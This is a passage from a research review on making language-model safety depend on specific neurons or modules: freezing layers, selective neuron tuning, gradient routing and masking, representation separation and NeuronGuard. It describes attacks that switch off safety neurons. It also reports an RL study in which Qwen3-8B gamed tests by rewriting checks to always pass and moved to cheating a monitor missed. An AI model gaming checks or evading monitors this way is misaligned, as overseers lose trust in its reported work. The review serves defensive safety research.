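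In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the first 18 layers (0 to 17) during harmful fine-tuning moved the damage to later layers. The researchers first fine-tuned the model without freezing any layers, then copied the original model's activations into the damaged one, one layer at a time. This restored refusals from layer 15 onwards. When they repeated the fine-tuning with the 18 layers frozen, copying restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28. The frozen layers still computed exactly what they had before, but later layers no longer turned the result into a refusal.

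The measured effect of freezing also depends on how researchers score safety, because counting only standard refusals can miss partial protection. In the six models with longer frozen runs, a second judge rated replies by content and found fewer unsafe ones with freezing than without it. In OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, while freezing the same number of other layers had almost no effect. Across the six models, the share of replies that the judge rated safe but that contained no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these replies included a legal or ethical warning.

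*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tries to make safety depend on more of the network. It freezes the safety neurons it finds and gradually removes the most important ones during training, so that new safety neurons form elsewhere. If new neurons can take over, the original set was not the only possible one. This fits the low overlap Li and colleagues found between repeated searches.

### Training only selected neurons

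Selective tuning changes only the units that seem most relevant to safety, whereas freezing methods keep those units fixed. In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for MLP neurons that influence safe replies to harmful requests disguised by misleading prompts, and for others that influence useful replies to ordinary questions. They learn a multiplier for each selected neuron's activation and leave the weights unchanged. Training alternates between adjusting the multipliers on one set of examples and checking them on another, and the objective includes both safety and usefulness.

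The table shows how often four models refused harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before, after | Harmless requests refused: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.6%, 91.6% | 1%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8%, 49.7% | 2%, 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9%, 53.1% | 3%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.0%, 65.0% | 2%, 4% |

The method made all four models much safer without many extra refusals, though Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.4% to 60.9%. The choice of neurons mattered, since without the search step the same model refused only 8.5% of harmful requests, fewer than before tuning.

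But the neurons selected for safety and for usefulness don't seem to be separate. Pan and colleagues found 64 to 104 neurons on both lists, depending on how many they selected, and concluded that the two roles are "not fully separable". Chance alone would produce an overlap of only about nine in Llama-3.1-8B, even with their longest lists of 2,000 neurons each. With 500 usefulness neurons, adjusting 2,000 safety neurons instead of 500 raised refusals of harmful requests from 41% to 84%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 7% and made the text of replies to those requests less varied, reducing its entropy from 6.1 to 4.3 bits.

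*NeST* trains weights instead of multipliers. It uses a probe to find neurons that respond to harmful prompts, groups those that respond alike, and learns one shared change for each group. The training examples pair plainly harmful requests with refusals and ordinary questions with helpful answers. The test uses requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. On average across ten text models, the share of these requests that succeeded fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 1.0%, but *NeST* trained only about 400,000 parameters per model. LoRA, which trained about ten times as many parameters without targeting safety neurons, lowered it to 7.6%.

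The neurons also remained useful after other training. The researchers took ten models that developers had adapted for purposes such as medicine or programming, and in each one they trained the neurons they had found in the original version. The success rate of disguised requests fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

These gains came with lower average accuracy, which fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on maths problems, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The tuned models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. They were also ordinary reasoning questions, so the result gives little evidence of how the models treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

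*NeST*'s advantage over LoRA also depends on the judge. Under a different judge, the attack success rate was 17.0% for the original models, 4.4% after LoRA and 3.9% after *NeST*. LoRA thus did almost as well without looking for safety neurons, though it trained more parameters. SN-Tune, an earlier method that does select safety neurons, slightly raised the attack success rate, to 50.4%, according to the main judge.

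Successful tuning shows that changing the selected neurons is enough to make a model safer, but it doesn't show that those neurons affect only safety. In the two-weight example, training *w*₂ alone improves both privacy and fairness because *w*₂ affects both. Tuning the selected neurons can also work even when freezing them fails. If many parts of a network can change whether it refuses, training one of them may be enough to restore refusals, but if only one is frozen, changes to the others can still remove them.

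To test whether *NeST*'s neurons have a special role, we could train the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, with the same grouping and data. *NeST*'s comparisons vary how many neurons it selects and how they share changes, so they don't answer this question. If random neurons made the models just as safe, the method would still be an efficient way to train them, but we would learn little from its success about where the models handle safety.

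## Training a network so that chosen units are separate from the start

The methods described so far look for separate units in a network that wasn't trained to have them. Developers can instead use labels during training to choose which units learn a given category. The theorem about unlabelled data doesn't apply to this approach, because the labels identify the factor to be separated. But the labels may be incomplete, and the labelled category may share much of its content with the rest of what the network learns.

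### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Label training examples that teach the capability to be isolated, such as texts about viruses.
2. Train on all the data. For a labelled example, compute the output as usual, but mask the gradients so that the example changes only a chosen set of weights.
3. After training, ablate the chosen weights.

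Data filtering, which deletes the labelled examples before training, is simpler and works very well if the labels are complete. Gradient routing is meant for cases where they aren't. Suppose a network's answer to a question about viruses is *r* + *f*, the right answer is 1, and we plan to remove *f*. Both weights start at 0, and training lowers the loss ½(1 − *r* − *f*)². Each unlabelled example raises both weights equally, while each labelled one raises only *f*. If a share *p* of the examples is labelled, *r* grows 1 − *p* times as fast as *f* until they add up to 1, which gives

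*r* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

With half the examples labelled, *r* ends at 1/3, so removing *f* takes away two thirds of the answer. Filtering out the labelled examples would take away nothing, because the network can learn the full answer from the unlabelled half. As the chosen weights improve, they leave less error for the other weights to correct, even on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The test also needs a control trained without labels, because *r* is then 1/2 and removing *f* still halves the answer.

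Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a 28-million-parameter model's ability to predict children's stories that mention forests or trees. Whenever some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of the stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

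The separation was weaker in a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons were far from specific to virology. The effect became selective only after further training. After the researchers had repaired the model with ordinary text and retrained it on two virology texts, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology texts and 0.03 higher on ordinary web text.

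### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version that treats three kinds of data differently.

| Training data | Removable weights when computing the output | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as knowledge to remove | On | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as other knowledge | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

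The second row trains the network to work without the removable weights, which should limit the kind of damage seen in the virology test.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They then removed the model's knowledge of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak was therefore equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled text, whereas filtering would leak all of it. The leak stayed below 2% with up to 40% unlabelled, and it was smaller in larger models. However, Spanish is an easy case because nearly every word distinguishes it from English.

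Biology is harder to isolate, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some of it. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using automatic topic labels. They compared masking to two filters. The weak filter deleted only biology articles, and the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high figure means poor knowledge of the subject.

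| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters' figures for general knowledge are negative because the filtered models trained on extra general articles in place of the deleted ones. Masking removed the most biology knowledge. It reduced knowledge of related subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak filter did.

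Masking had mainly prevented the model from learning biology, since its figure for the subject was already 85% before ablation. In a looser version, which let biology articles change some shared weights, the figure rose from 30% before ablation to 88% after. This is better evidence of a separate unit, because the network had learned much of the subject and lost that knowledge when the unit was removed.

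Shilov and colleagues also retrained the main version on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned. It needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the weakly filtered one (325). A model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 50. Because the masked model started with slightly worse general knowledge, the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general knowledge. The masked model still took about as long as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been easy to restore.

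*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters and several removable modules, one for each subject. With half the labels missing, the model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% figure is high partly because much of the skill needed to predict specialised text is general knowledge of language.

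### Labels that miss a whole kind of example

In these experiments, the researchers left examples unlabelled at random, but real labels often miss one kind of example entirely. A classifier used for labelling might recognise requests for home addresses but not requests for medical records. If the two kinds depend on different weights, learning from the first does not help the chosen units absorb the second.

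Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested such incomplete labels. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model could solve these honestly or cheat by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passed, removing a rule from the test, or switching to an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised what the monitor flagged, the model learned to remove the rule instead, and did so on about 26% of attempts.

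Gradient routing left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts update only a removable set of added neurons. The model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before those neurons were removed and almost never afterwards. A model with the same added neurons but no gradient routing still cheated on about 22% of attempts after their removal, so the routing contributed to the drop.

This is weaker evidence about blind spots than it seems. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training, probably because the model was already earning its reward through the detected kind. In some of the six simpler environments, undetected cheating did occur throughout training, and routing suppressed it better than penalties or filtering. But the missed cases were sometimes very similar to the detected ones. In one environment, the model earned extra reward for words such as "actually", "exactly"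 and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed".

Researchers also disagree about how well absorption explains the results. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger updates in the removable weights than unlabelled English did. Ward and colleagues did not see such a strong separation in exploratory experiments, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. They add that routing can fail if what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds of cheating.

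### Training representations apart

TELLME, a method from Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond External Monitors*, separates behaviours without assigning them to particular weights. It fine-tunes a finished model so that examples of the same behaviour produce similar activations in a chosen layer and examples of different behaviours produce dissimilar ones. For two examples *x* and *y* of one behaviour, the loss is

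−ln [exp(*s*(*x*, *y*)/σ) / Σ exp(*s*(*x*, *y*′)/σ)],

where *s* is the cosine similarity of their activations, σ is a constant, and the sum runs over *y* and one example *y*′ of each other behaviour in the batch. Suppose there are two behaviours and σ is 0.1. If the similarity is 0.9 within a behaviour and 0.8 between behaviours, the loss is 0.31. Lowering the second figure to 0.2 reduces it to 0.001. Further terms in the objective keep the model's activations on ordinary conversations, and usually its outputs, close to the original.

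Chen and colleagues tested whether this made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters easier to monitor. The tasks were to detect harmful content, identify the type of risk and detect misaligned behaviour. The accuracy of a simple monitor that compares each activation with the mean activation for every behaviour rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points. A linear probe improved less, by 5.6 points, presumably because it could already find a useful direction in the original model. For identifying risks in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 78.8%.

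The training also changed the models' outputs. The next table shows the results when Chen and colleagues separated safe from harmful examples and dropped the constraint on outputs.

| Model | Safe replies: before, after | Harmless requests refused: before, after | General ability: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1%, 95.5% | 6.4%, 18.0% | 67.1, 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1%, 98.7% | 16.0%, 23.2% | 70.6, 71.0 |
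| Mistral-7B | 84.3%, 96.2% | 14.4%, 9.2% | 51.6, 49.6 |

The loss treats safe and harmful examples symmetrically, so it is surprising that the models became safer. Perhaps they already had a mechanism for refusing, and a stronger signal of harm triggered it more often. That would explain why Llama and Qwen also refused more harmless requests. Mistral refused fewer harmless requests, which is better evidence that separation helped it distinguish them from harmful ones. A useful control would be to train the same models to separate requests by an irrelevant property, such as length, and see whether their safety scores also rise.

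Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TELLME's, looked for the same relationship across released models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 951.76 on a measure of how separately a model encodes safe and unsafe behaviour, and 86.97% on a test of resistance to harmful requests. InternLM3-8B scored 285.37 on separation, and they describe it as less robust. But Qwen2.5-72B is nine times the size of InternLM3-8B, so the comparison can't show that separation caused the difference. TELLME's comparison of a model before and after training is more informative, although the training changes the whole model and TELLME doesn't test whether one behaviour can then be changed without affecting others.

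### Spreading safety over more neurons

If a few neurons control refusals, someone with access to the weights can disable refusals by switching off those neurons. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to keep refusing without them. During fine-tuning, they fit a probe in each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and select the 5% of neurons with the highest probe weights. They switch these neurons off and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, which forces other neurons to produce the refusals. They repeat the search every 200 steps, so they also switch off neurons that have recently started producing refusals.

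The table shows how often an attack that disables safety neurons produced unsafe replies from models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Model | No defence | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 2% |

When the researchers selected the neurons only once, the figure for Llama was 29%. This suggests that repeated searches matter, although this version also used a different selection method. NeuronGuard usually lowered accuracy on the task the user wanted the model to learn by 1 to 4 percentage points, and by 7 points for Qwen on maths problems. Gao and colleagues measured only accuracy on such tasks and unsafe replies to harmful requests, so they could have missed a rise in refusals of harmless questions.

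They also offer a formal guarantee, but it doesn't describe spreading. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of *s* safety neurons independently with probability α, and that one success is enough. The attack then works with probability

1 − (1 − α)ˢ.

With α = 0.1, the formula gives 0.88 for 20 neurons and 0.34 for four. The theorem's improvement comes from treating the neurons switched off in training as no longer exploitable, which reduces *s*. By the same formula, spreading safety over more neurons would increase *s* and make the attack more likely to work. The formula suits a system that fails when any one neuron fails, whereas NeuronGuard is meant to provide backups, so that an attacker must disable many neurons at once.

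The evidence therefore comes from the experiments. The most relevant one simulates an attacker who searches for safety neurons again after each round of removal, and Gao and colleagues report that the model remained robust. But their six main attacks only use misleading prompts or remove neurons. An attacker with the weights could also retrain the model, which may disable backups that survive the removal of neurons.

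### Concentrating or spreading

Concentrating dangerous knowledge helps developers remove it, while spreading refusals across many neurons helps make them hard to remove. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because one model could keep virology in a removable module and support refusals with many neurons elsewhere. Developers would have to delete the module from any copy given to untrusted users, because Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on restores its capability.

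The choice is harder when developers want to inspect a function as well as protect it. If one small unit handles privacy, a monitor can read that unit and engineers can correct it, but a single change can also disable it. Spreading the function across hundreds of neurons can help it survive damage, but engineers then have no single place to correct a model that refuses too often.

A function can be spread across many neurons without being entangled with other functions, though. A hundred neurons that handle only privacy are modular but not compact. NeuronGuard isn't designed for this, since it uses whatever neurons are available, and many of them probably serve other functions. Developers could instead reserve several separate modules for the same safety function and train the model to work when any one is missing. None of these studies tests that design.

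### Checking the result

The training labels show where developers intended the network to learn something, but other parts may have learned it too. Cloud and colleagues checked for this in a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of the numbers and 5–9 to the second, then trained a new decoder on each half to reconstruct every digit. The decoder for the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced almost the same blur for each of 0–4. A good leakage test requires a new decoder that receives all 16 numbers together, as this one did.

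For a language model, developers should also remove the unit and measure performance on the target subject and on related subjects, using the controls described for interventions. They need the scores from before removal too, because a unit that never learned the subject would otherwise pass. The retraining test should compare the retrained model with one that never saw the labelled data and is equally good at everything else. To find blind spots, developers need test examples of kinds that the original labels missed, and someone has to identify these by another method.

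None of these checks can show where one category should end and another begin. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that coordinate too. This helps when the labels for a dangerous subject are incomplete, because knowledge from related unlabeled examples also ends up in the removable unit. But harmless knowledge can end up there the same way. No theorem shows that training will put unlabeled virology in the unit and keep similar medical knowledge out.
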